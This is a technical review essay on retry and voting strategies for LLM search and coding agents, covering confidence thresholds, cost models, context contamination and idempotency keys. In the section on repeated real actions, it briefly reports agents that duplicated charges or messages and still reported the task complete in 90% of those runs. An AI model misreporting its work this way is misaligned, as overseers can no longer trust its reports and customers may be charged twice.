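Ou and colleagues set the threshold on a different set of search questions, SailorFog-QA, because tuning it on BrowseComp would have inflated the results. They had the agent try 500 of these questions once each, then chose the lowest threshold at which the answers that passed were at least *k*% more accurate than all the answers together. The improvement is relative, so if the agent gets 40% of the questions right and *k* is 20, at least 48% of the passing answers must be right. Raising *k* made the final results more accurate but required more attempts. Going from 5 to 10 helped much more than going from 10 to 20.

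There are three versions of the method, which differ in what a new attempt receives:

- **BrowseConf-Zero** starts afresh with only the question, much as BrowseMaster's planner does after clearing its context.
- **BrowseConf-Summary** adds a summary of the evidence so far, promising links the agent has not opened, and the lines of search it has tried.
- **BrowseConf-Neg** lists the earlier answers as incorrect and tells the agent not to repeat them unless they turn out to be right after all.

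One question asks for a short film from 2018 to 2020 about a bullied high-school student. Its clues about the director include a horror anthology based on folktales and a cousin with two psychology degrees. The first attempt took 71 steps and ended with *Dead Kids*, at 82% confidence, although the agent had noted that this was a feature film. The software rejected the answer, and BrowseConf-Zero started again. The second attempt found the correct film, *Lipstick*, in 18 steps, at 96% confidence. The first attempt had followed a wrong lead early and never recovered, so starting over took less work than continuing the search would have.

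### Retries compared with voting

The simplest alternative is to run a fixed number of attempts and return the most common answer. A confidence-weighted vote instead adds up the stated confidence for each answer and returns the one with the highest total. The next table gives accuracy and the average number of attempts per question. "Chinese" refers to BrowseComp-zh.

| | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
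|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One attempt** | 33.8% / 1 | 38.0% / 1 | 29.5% / 1 | 51.1% / 1 |
| **Majority vote** | 47.5% / 10 | 50.5% / 10 | 36.7% / 10 | 59.9% / 10 |
| **Confidence-weighted vote** | 52.2% / 10 | 53.3% / 10 | 38.7% / 10 | 59.9% / 10 |
| **BrowseConf-Zero** | 52.1% / 3.76 | 51.6% / 2.32 | 41.3% / 5.67 | 59.2% / 3.43 |
| **BrowseConf-Summary** | 48.7% / 3.31 | 49.2% / 2.06 | 40.1% / 5.55 | 53.4% / 3.74 |
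| **BrowseConf-Neg** | 54.5% / 3.87 | 54.0% / 2.43 | 41.8% / 5.72 | 54.3% / 3.68 |
| **Any of ten right** | 70.3% / 10 | 74.7% / 10 | 68.6% / 10 | 82.0% / 10 |

With gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, BrowseConf-Neg beat the majority vote by 7 points and used 39% as many attempts. Its lead over the confidence-weighted vote was only 2.3 points, which could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2 points if the test used all 1,266 questions. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from using the agent's confidence at all, whether to weight votes or to trigger retries. The clearer advantage of triggering retries this way is that it takes fewer attempts.

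DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better with retries than with voting on the Chinese questions. BrowseConf-Zero came within a point of voting with about a third of the attempts, but the other two versions were more than 5 points behind. DeepSeek got half of these questions right on the first attempt, so more of its rejected answers were probably right, and BrowseConf-Neg then instructed it to avoid them.

The last row shows how much an agent could gain by choosing better among its answers. An agent that always recognized a right answer would have scored 70.3% in the first column, 16 points more than BrowseConf-Neg. Newer models show a similar gap. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) ran five models eight times each on up to 150 BrowseComp questions. GLM-5.1, the best model, scored 57.8% on an average attempt and 72.6% by majority vote, but at least one of its eight attempts was right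 on 92.6% of the questions. For the other four models, the gap between the majority vote and any right answer was 11 to 21 points.

#### A fairer budget for voting

Ou and colleagues tested voting only with ten attempts, so their results do not show how well a vote of four would have done. It might score nearly as well as a vote of ten, in which case much of the saving from retries would disappear.

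Voting can also stop early. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) stopped sampling once one answer was far enough ahead, given the model's confidence in each sample. On five sets of reasoning problems, this cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. The same percentage reduction would bring ten attempts down to 4.2, close to BrowseConf-Neg's 3.87. The reduction could be smaller on BrowseComp, because search attempts may agree less often than answers to reasoning problems. Even so, a vote that stops early would be a much fairer comparison for BrowseConf-Neg than a fixed vote of ten.

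Better weights can help too. Kook and colleagues weighted each answer by how much of its wording appeared in a document that the search agent had retrieved. With four attempts, this matched the accuracy of eight attempts weighted by token probabilities. Token probabilities worked less well because the typical attempt copied 93% of its content words from retrieved documents, and a model assigns a high probability to a word it is copying, whether or not the document is relevant. Attempts at the same question therefore got similar scores. The stated confidence that BrowseConf uses may not have this problem.

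Counting attempts also leaves token use uncertain. Ou and colleagues describe a large saving in tokens, but their comparison with voting counts attempts, and a single attempt can take 7 steps or 70. The questions that trigger retries are harder than average and probably take more steps, so 3.87 attempts may use more than 39% of the tokens that ten use. But later attempts are shorter if they receive information from earlier ones. The conference version, *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the same table and still counts attempts. Retries can also take longer than voting, because ten votes can run at the same time, while a retry has to wait for the previous attempt to finish.

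### Accuracy and cost from three rates

A short calculation shows what a trigger has to do. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *a* the chance that the agent accepts a right answer, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Assume for now that every attempt has the same chances and that the agent keeps trying until it accepts something. The chance that it accepts an attempt is

*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

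The final answer is right with probability *p* × *a* / *s*, and the agent makes 1/*s* attempts on average.

Suppose that *p* is 30%, *a* is 70% and *b* is 15%. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right and the agent accepts 21 of them. It also accepts 10.5 of the 70 wrong ones. It therefore accepts 31.5 attempts in 100, so it needs 3.2 attempts on average to accept an answer, and 67% of the answers it accepts are right (21 out of 31.5). The next table keeps *p* at 30% and changes the trigger.

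| Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Final accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 15% | 67% | 3.2 |
| **70%** | 50% | 37.5% | 1.8 |
| **70%** | 70% | 30% | 1.4 |
| **40%** | 5% | 77% | 6.5 |

If *b* rises to 50%, retrying becomes cheaper but gains only 7.5 points. If *a* and *b* are equal, the agent gains nothing from its extra attempts, because it throws away right and wrong answers at the same rate. The last row shows how a stricter threshold might raise accuracy by 10 points over the first row while doubling the cost.

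*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result as odds. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by *a*/*b*. In the first row, the odds start at 3 to 7 and *a*/*b* is 4.67, so the final odds are 2 to 1. More retries can't raise the odds further, because each new attempt goes through the same check.

For the web research agents in *Last Step Matters*, 38% of answers were correct (*p*). About 84% of the correct answers (*a*) and 24% of the wrong ones (*b*) met a 90% confidence threshold. If attempts were independent, retrying until an answer met the threshold would raise accuracy from 38% to 68% and take 2.1 attempts on average.

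The formulas also suggest why BrowseConf-Summary had the lowest accuracy of the three versions in all four columns of the earlier table. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary of a wrong attempt can make the next attempt overconfident in the same wrong answer. This would raise *b*, which lowers both accuracy and the number of attempts. BrowseConf-Summary did need the fewest attempts in three of the four columns. (Ou and colleagues state that it always did, but on the Chinese questions with DeepSeek it needed the most.)

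#### Adding a cap

Real agents stop after some number of attempts, *N*. The agent rejects all *N* with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*. The chance that it accepts a right answer within the cap is therefore

(*p* × *a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

and the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*) / *s*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the first formula for a system that generates *N* answers and picks at random among those a checker accepts. An agent that takes the first accepted answer has the same chance of being right, but it can stop early.

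With the rates from the first row of the table and a cap of three attempts, the agent accepts a right answer 45% of the time and makes 2.2 attempts on average. It rejects all three answers 32% of the time. If it then returns one of them at random, that answer is right 13% of the time, which brings total accuracy to 49%. Returning the one with the highest confidence, as BrowseConf does, should be somewhat more accurate. With a cap of ten, accuracy is about 65% and the agent makes 3.1 attempts on average.

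Ou and colleagues plot BrowseConf-Zero's accuracy after each attempt from one to ten, but the curve probably understates how accurate an agent would be with a low cap on attempts. After one attempt, the plotted accuracy is below that of a single ordinary attempt, and with the strictest confidence threshold it jumps at the tenth. Both would happen if they counted a low-confidence answer as wrong until the agent ran out of attempts. An agent capped at one attempt would return its only answer and score the same as a single ordinary attempt.

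### Why later attempts are worth less

The calculations so far treat all questions as equally hard. If that were true for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, its success rate of 33.8% per attempt would produce at least one correct answer in ten attempts on 98% of questions. The actual figure was 70.3%, so the agent evidently fails some questions repeatedly.

The figures are close to what we would see if the agent could never answer 30% of the questions and got each of the others right 48% of the time. Its average would then be 34%, and at least one of ten attempts would be right on 70% of the questions. Iyengar found a similar pattern in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If every attempt at every problem had that chance of success, ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of them. Its success rates on the individual problems implied only 61%, because it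 almost never solved 44 of the 128.

This changes the value of retries a good deal. Suppose the agent gets half of the questions right 60% of the time and never gets the other half right, so the average is still 30%, and *a* and *b* are still 70% and 15%.

| | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on one attempt** | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| **Right after retries, no cap** | 87.5% | 0% | 44% |
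| **Average attempts, no cap** | 2.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| **Right after retries, cap of three** | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| **Average attempts, cap of three** | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

When questions vary in difficulty, accuracy rises to only 44%, compared with 67% when all are equally hard, and the average number of attempts rises from 3.2 to 4.4. Three quarters of the attempts go to questions the agent cannot answer. A good trigger increases spending on those questions because it keeps rejecting wrong answers. Capping attempts at three keeps most of the accuracy gain and halves the cost.

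Answers that the agent accepts on later attempts are also less reliable. In this example, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 67% of the time. The rate falls to 58% on the second attempt, 48% on the third and 27% on the fifth, because most of the questions still open by then are ones the agent cannot answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after the second attempt and report that it has no answer.

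Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in code. They had models write 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, took the first that passed the standard tests, and then checked it against a more thorough set. When they penalized programs that passed the standard tests but failed the more thorough ones, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free. Weaker models produced more of these programs. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

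Different models' errors also overlap, so giving the retry to another model or adding judges does not fully solve the problem. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B could solve. In another test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote among more judges can even make accepted answers less reliable, if it raises *b* by a larger factor than *a*.

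Iyengar recommends running a small trial on questions with known answers, usually with 8 to 64 samples each, and using the results to choose the models, the number of attempts and the strictness of the check. On new questions, these choices came within 0.8 points of the best possible ones, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. A trial for a search agent would be expensive, but BrowseConf already needs 500 attempts on separate questions to set its threshold. Repeating some of those questions would show how many the agent can never answer.

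### What to keep from a failed attempt

Evidence from a failed attempt can make later attempts shorter. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp, attempts that received a summary or a list of earlier answers took far fewer steps than the first attempt, with most of the drop between the first and the second. Attempts that started afresh were about as long as the first. In one BrowseConf-Neg run, the first two attempts took about 60 steps each and the third found the right answer in 7. The model ignored the list of forbidden answers in its reasoning on the second attempt, but used it on the third to avoid a wrong path.

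Carrying over the full record of a failure is riskier, because models tend to repeat mistakes that are in their context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a wrong solution along with each problem and told them to check it before solving the problem. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 66.8% with no earlier solution in its context, 55.3% with one wrong solution and 40.4% with two. Stronger models lost less. With one wrong solution, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%.

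Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where four numbers have to make 24, their new solutions were still closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts kept improving.

BrowseConf-Neg shows that a retry can use earlier failures without this penalty. It passes on only the rejected answers, not the reasoning behind them. With gpt-oss-120b, a model that wrong solutions had misled in mathematics, it scored 2.4 points higher than BrowseConf-Zero on each benchmark. Those differences could be chance, but there is no sign that passing on the rejected answers did harm. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Its search agent discards its whole context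 before exploring a new path and uses a second run of the same model to check each candidate answer.

#### A model of context contamination

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, tried to put a formula to the damage. The model assumes that an attempt has *T* steps, all of which have to succeed. Each step fails with probability *e*₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability, *e*₁, in every attempt after a failure, because the failed work is still in the context. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is *p*₀ = (1 − *e*₀)^*T* at first and *p*₁ = (1 − *e*₁)^*T* afterward. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is then

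1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1).

If each of 20 steps fails 5% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and contamination doubles this to 10% on retries, the first attempt succeeds 36% of the time and each later one 12%. At least one of three attempts then succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 74% if the agent clears its context before each retry. This part of the theory is sound, but the advantage of a clean start follows from the assumption that old failures raise the error rate. We can use the formula to calculate how much contamination would lower the success rate under that assumption, but not to test whether the assumption is true.

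Yang's formula for the best number of steps per attempt under a fixed budget is wrong. Yang mistakes a maximum for a minimum in the proof, so by the proof's own equations the recommended number is the worst choice.

The data do not show that contamination happened. Yang used two figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which describes a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of software bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have fixed 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to contamination and calculates that later attempts succeeded only 11.3% of the time. The model matches the 81.2% almost exactly because Yang chose its one free value to fit that number. The estimate that contamination made each step 7.1 times as likely to fail also depends on an assumption of eight steps per attempt.

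Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and does not say that later attempts could see the earlier ones. Differences in difficulty between bugs would explain the result just as well. If the agent had a 94% chance of fixing 81.2% of the bugs on each attempt and could never fix the rest, it would get the same two scores without any contamination. Yang also reports larger shortfalls for two coding agents that started afresh each time. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Yang accepts that difficulty caused those gaps but does not consider it for Verdent. Cheng and colleagues provide much better evidence for clearing the context, because they compared the same problems with and without a failed solution.

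### When a retry repeats a real action

Unnecessary retries waste only tokens when an agent is searching, but they can do real damage when it sends emails, charges cards or deploys software, because it may repeat an action that already worked. This often starts with a timeout, which leaves the agent with no direct way to find out whether the service carried out its request.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) defines two situations in which retrying is justified. Either there is proof that the first request ended without doing anything and cannot take effect later, or the request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize repeats so that two requests with the same key have only one effect. Looking up the result and finding nothing is not enough, because the request may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up in the lookup yet.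 A retry without a key creates a duplicate in the last two cases, and an agent that never retries leaves the job undone in the first.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models reuse a valid key when they have one. The four synthetic tasks were to start an automated build, open an issue, publish a release and post a review comment. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key. When the prompt also mentioned an invalid key as a "candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, tried the invalid one in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the same invalid key an "alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39. The test is too small and artificial to measure how often this would happen in practice, but it shows that a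 small change in wording can stop a model from retrying safely.

If a service does not accept keys, the agent can at least check whether its request took effect before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put such a check in the software around the tools. After an unclear failure, the software checks the system's state and repeats the request only if the intended change is missing. It also attaches a key where the service allows one. They tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks in a simulator. One task activates a customer's account and sends a welcome message, and the other records an invoice.

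At the highest rate of faults, the checks reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task (25 runs per figure). However, the comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so an ordinary agent might have made fewer duplicates even without the checks. With the checks, every run of the customer task counted as a success, even the 20% that repeated an action, because the success condition covers the customer's status and not the number of messages.

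In a separate test of the components, checking seemed to matter more than retrying. An agent that retried blindly succeeded 58% of the time, one that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded 72% of the time, and one that checked but never retried succeeded 80% of the time. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but each retry could also introduce another fault, so some retries plausibly did more harm than good.

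Checking for a result before retrying reliably prevents duplicates only if the first request has already taken effect or never will. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated tasks with nine recent models to separate lost replies from delayed requests. When the request had gone through but the reply was lost, the best models checked first and created a duplicate 0.5% of the time. When the request was still in progress, they checked, found nothing, tried again and created a duplicate 56% of the time. Waiting longer before checking solves this if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but Li notes that few do.

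Keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the models used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Stated confidence would have been a poor safeguard, because the agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action.

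This makes a fresh start dangerous for agents that act on the world. An agent that clears its context loses its list of finished actions and the keys it used, so a new attempt could charge the same customer again under a new key. The software around the model has to store both and pass them to the next attempt, even if it discards everything else.

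## How do the number of exchanges and the cost change with task difficulty?

When a task is hard, a planner–executor agent can split it into more subtasks, or reject its own answer and try again. Both increase the number of exchanges and the cost. A developer who wants to reduce the cost needs to know which is responsible, because a better planner might reduce the number of subtasks, while a lower cap on attempts would reduce the number of retries.

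### BrowseMaster's count of exchanges

Pang and colleagues counted the exchanges between BrowseMaster's planner and executor on each benchmark. BrowseComp took more exchanges than GAIA, which they attribute to BrowseComp being more difficult. They say the planner breaks complex tasks into more subtasks and also retries more often because its confidence is low.

The total number of exchanges doesn't show how much splitting and retries each contribute. Twelve exchanges could be one attempt with twelve subtasks or three attempts with four subtasks each. Splitting clearly makes some difference, since neither of the printed runs includes a retry, yet the one about *LocoRoco* has three exchanges and the one about the museum has at least five. In the museum run, the planner requested lists of aquariums in two states and two lists of museums before it checked the name change.

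The benchmarks also differ in ways other than difficulty. For example, some GAIA questions may depend on reasoning that the planner can do without the executor. The planner's confidence could also be less reliable on one benchmark than on the other, which would change the number of retries even if the questions were equally hard. BrowseMaster failed 70% of the BrowseComp questions but only 32% of the GAIA questions, so if failed runs tend to be long, they inflate the BrowseComp count more. Comparing easy and hard questions within BrowseComp would avoid most of these problems.

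### Subtasks times attempts

The expected number of exchanges on a task is

subtasks per attempt × expected number of attempts.

The formula in the previous section gives the expected number of attempts per subtask from the cap on attempts and the chance that the agent accepts each attempt. With a cap of ten, an easy task with three subtasks and a 90% chance of acceptance takes 1.1 attempts per subtask on average, or 3.3 exchanges in total. A hard task with eight subtasks and a 20% chance of acceptance takes 4.5 attempts per subtask, or about 36 exchanges. The table also shows the effect of changing only the number of subtasks or only the chance of acceptance.

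| | 90% chance of acceptance | 20% chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **3 subtasks** | 3.3 exchanges | 13.4 exchanges |
| **8 subtasks** | 8.9 exchanges | 35.7 exchanges |

The hard task takes almost 11 times as many exchanges as the easy one because finer splitting multiplies the number by 2.7 and retries multiply it by 4.0. The total alone is not enough to separate the two effects, since about 13 exchanges could come from three subtasks with frequent retries or from twelve subtasks with hardly any.

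The number of exchanges also depends on the agent's settings. With a cap of three attempts, the hard task takes about 20 exchanges and the easy one still takes 3.3, so the ratio drops from 11 to 6 although the tasks are the same. Overconfidence also lowers the number. If the agent accepted 60% of its attempts at the hard task, most of them wrong, it would need only 13 exchanges, and the task would look much easier than it is.

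Averages for a whole benchmark can be misleading too. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent averages 5.5 subtasks per attempt and 2.8 attempts per task. Multiplying these gives 15.3 exchanges per task, but the true average is 19.5 because the agent makes more attempts at tasks with more subtasks. A developer therefore has to log the number of subtasks and attempts for each task.

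### From exchanges to dollars

In the earlier mixed-pair example, GPT-6.2 Astra plans and GPT-6.2 Sol executes, with ten steps per subtask. At those models' prices, one attempt costs $0.19 with three subtasks and $0.48 with eight. Multiplying by the expected number of attempts gives $0.21 for the easy task and $2.13 for the hard one. The cost rises about tenfold, nearly in proportion to the number of exchanges. If one task in ten is hard, hard tasks account for 53% of the total cost.

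This assumes that every exchange costs about the same, but the subtasks of a hard task may also take more steps. If the number of exchanges stays the same but the executor needs 20 steps per subtask instead of 10, the hard task costs $4.07, nearly 20 times as much as the easy one.

Making each step cheaper can also raise the total cost if the agent then needs more steps. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

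### How often PaT and FunCoder split a problem

Yoon and colleagues measured splitting separately in programming experiments, recording how often PaT and FunCoder split the 500 competition problems. PaT plans only after five candidate programs have failed, while FunCoder plans first. They grouped the problems by difficulty rating, which doesn't depend on how either agent behaved. The table gives their results for Qwen3 4B.

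| Difficulty | Split by FunCoder | Split by PaT | Solved with five candidates, no planner | Solved by PaT | Extra problems solved per 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 6.8% | 24.6% | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40 |
| **Medium** | 6.0% | 38.6% | 29.5% | 40.2% | 28 |
| **Hard** | 19.5% | 44.8% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 15 |
| **Expert** | 25.4% | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Both agents split hard problems more often than easy ones. From easy to expert problems, PaT's splitting rate rose by many more percentage points than FunCoder's, which supports Yoon and colleagues' description of PaT's response to difficulty as much more dynamic. But FunCoder's rate rose more in proportion, by a factor of 3.7 compared with 2.9 for PaT.

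The last column divides PaT's gain over five candidates by its splitting rate. This measure is rough because the two methods choose among their candidates differently, but the trend is steep. PaT split the expert problems most often but solved none of them.

Under its own rule, PaT probably should have split even more of the difficult problems. It skips the planner only if a candidate program passes every test, yet it left 29% of the expert problems whole and solved none. Unless the planner sometimes failed to produce a split, a wrong program must have passed the model's own tests on all of those. On hard problems, PaT left 55% whole and solved at most 15%, so it accepted a wrong first program on at least 40%. These problems cost little because PaT did not detect that it had failed.

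### Extra work in competition mathematics

*STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs several kinds of extra work separately. It uses GPT-5.5 in three roles: the Reasoner, the Verifier and the Meta-Strategist. The Reasoner first explores the problem, and the run ends if it finds a solution that the Verifier accepts. Otherwise, the Reasoner acts as both planner and executor: it writes a plan, usually of six to ten steps, and carries it out while the Verifier checks each step. The Verifier can send the Reasoner back to an earlier step or propose a new plan. The Meta-Strategist, which keeps a record of the whole run, decides whether to replace the plan.

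The table covers five of the eight competitions. AIME problems have whole-number answers, while Putnam, USAMO and IMO problems require proofs. Apex 2025 is a set of 12 especially hard problems from recent contests. The last four columns are averages per run or per problem.

| Competition | Score of GPT-5.5 alone | Runs solved in exploration | Returns to an earlier step | New plans | Model calls | Minutes |
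|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2025** | 96.7% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 11.6 | 8 |
| **Putnam 2025** | 89.6% | 72.9% | 1.02 | 0.10 | 12.3 | 16 |
| **USAMO 2026** | 98.2% | 50.0% | 0.54 | 0.13 | 15.5 | 17 |
| **IMO 2025** | 70.8% | 45.5% | 1.09 | 0.14 | 19.6 | 55 |
| **Apex 2025** | 80.2% | 54.5% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 23.8 | 87 |

On AIME, the system almost never needed a plan. On Apex 2025, it went back to an earlier step far more often than it replaced the plan. Only 36% of the Apex runs went back at all, but those runs did so 3.8 times on average. The true averages may be higher, because the log covers 44 of the 48 Apex runs, and Wu and colleagues do not explain what happened in the other four.

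Apex problems took twice as many model calls as AIME problems but more than ten times as much time, mostly because the calls were longer. Counting calls or exchanges alone would therefore miss most of the increase in time.

Harder problems did not always take more effort. GPT-5.5 alone did about as well on USAMO as on AIME, but half of the USAMO runs reached the planning stage. Perhaps a proof contains more that the Verifier can flag than a whole-number answer does. GPT-5.5 alone scored lowest on IMO problems, yet they took fewer calls and less time than Apex problems.

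Wu and colleagues also tested whether exploring first helps, this time with GPT-5.2 in all three roles. Turning exploration off raised the average time from 10 to 18 minutes on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 157 to 121 minutes on IMO 2025, with no loss of accuracy on either. With only six IMO problems, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the rule that trying first saves money when the first attempt usually succeeds.

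### When the length of the run defines the difficulty

Some studies measure difficulty by the amount of work the agent does, so harder tasks take more work by definition. In *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026), an agent translated 64 problems, each in an easy and a hard version, into logic programs. It solved every problem in every run. To study how the agent's behaviour changed with difficulty, Szeider sorted the runs on the hard versions by how many times the agent executed code. Runs with up to ten executions counted as easier, and runs with more than 30 counted as the hardest.

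Classifying difficulty by the number of executions can put the same problem in two categories. On a variant of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, one run took 6 executions, which counts as easier, and another took 20, which counts as moderately difficult. In the first run, the agent wrote a correct program almost immediately. In the second, its first program was too slow, so it tested the rules on one to three disks before returning to four. Both runs found the same 19-move solution, but the first used 140,000 input tokens and the second used 690,000.

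Szeider found that the agent spent a larger share of its longer runs checking individual rules. This is not evidence about hard problems, because the versions Szeider designed to be hard sometimes took fewer executions than the easy ones. For example, the easy version of a nurse-scheduling problem took 19.5 executions on average, and the hard version took 5.3.

Task difficulty has to be measured independently of the run being analyzed. Zambrano and colleagues graded the difficulty of web tasks using 25 earlier runs without a separate planner. Human ratings are another option, but they are imprecise. In the SWE-bench study by Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the bugs that experts expected to fix in under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Of the bugs rated at over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes.

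### Do longer runs succeed more often?

Across tasks, longer runs fail more often. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-flash, running in an ordinary ReAct loop on BrowseComp-Plus, succeeded in 97.2% of the runs that ended within 20 actions and in 14.1% of those that took 61 to 100. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), the failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than the successful ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports the same pattern on three of four benchmarks. The exception, BFCL, ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, which cuts failing runs short.

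Differences in task difficulty could make failed runs longer on average than successful ones, even if run length had no effect on success. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and solves 90% of them, and takes 60 steps on every hard task and solves 20%. Over 100 tasks of each kind, its successful runs average 27 steps and its failed runs average 56, even though successful and failed runs on the same kind of task are equally long.

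In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs on the same task, for the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

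This does not show that more steps would help any particular agent, because the runs on each task came from different agents, and the better ones may just take more steps. Agents that read more code before their first edit and spent more of the run on testing tended to solve more tasks. They did this about equally on small and large fixes, so they weren't adjusting their effort to the task.

Repeated runs by one agent on the same task give a cleaner comparison, and in Bai and colleagues' runs, higher spending brought little benefit. Run length varies a lot by chance. *TokenCast* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at least eight times on each of 48 tasks and found a wide spread in token use on all four benchmarks. These results suggest that a run that happens to be long is not much more likely to succeed, though a developer who deliberately extends a run might still improve its chance of success.

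The best evidence on deliberately extending a run comes from experiments that add or remove extra work. BrowseConf's retries made the same agent much more accurate on BrowseComp. When Wu and colleagues prevented their system, again using GPT-5.2, from returning to earlier steps or replacing its plan, its score fell from 52.1% to 16.7% on Apex 2025 and from 91.7% to 37.5% on Putnam 2025.

However, the Putnam result overstates the value of going back. GPT-5.2 alone scored 76.0% on the same problems, much better than the restricted version, which seems to have become stuck on bad steps that GPT-5.2 would not have committed to in a single attempt. On Apex 2025, the restricted version scored about the same as GPT-5.2 alone (13.5%), so the ability to go back probably accounts for much of the gain there.

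One Apex problem shows how the extra work can help. GPT-5.5 alone usually gave the wrong answer, 3/4, and was right in only one of eight runs. The full system's first plan contained the same mistake. After three timeouts, each followed by a return to an earlier step, the Meta-Strategist concluded that the 3/4 bound was false, not just hard to prove. It ruled out the old approach and ordered a new plan, which led to the correct answer, 1/2.

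Extra calls can also simply repeat earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested their own version of TDP, which separates planning from execution, with GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Lite. It made a median of 86 model calls per task and solved 22.3%, while a ReAct agent made 15 calls and solved 60.3%. TDP repeated itself in 84% of its failed runs, and the ReAct agent in none. Some repetition is harmless, though. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs.

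Some tasks remain unsolved however much extra work agents do within the usual limits. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 agents failed on 55 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, which took up 12.4% of the total computation. Twelve of these tasks needed at most ten lines changed in one file. In one, a plotting library saved a doubled screen resolution with each figure, so the value doubled again every time someone reloaded the figure. The best agent spent 61 steps changing how the library draws to the screen, but the fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure.

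The number of extra tokens used on failed tasks depends heavily on the model. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that all eight models failed with the 230 that all eight solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per task on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.
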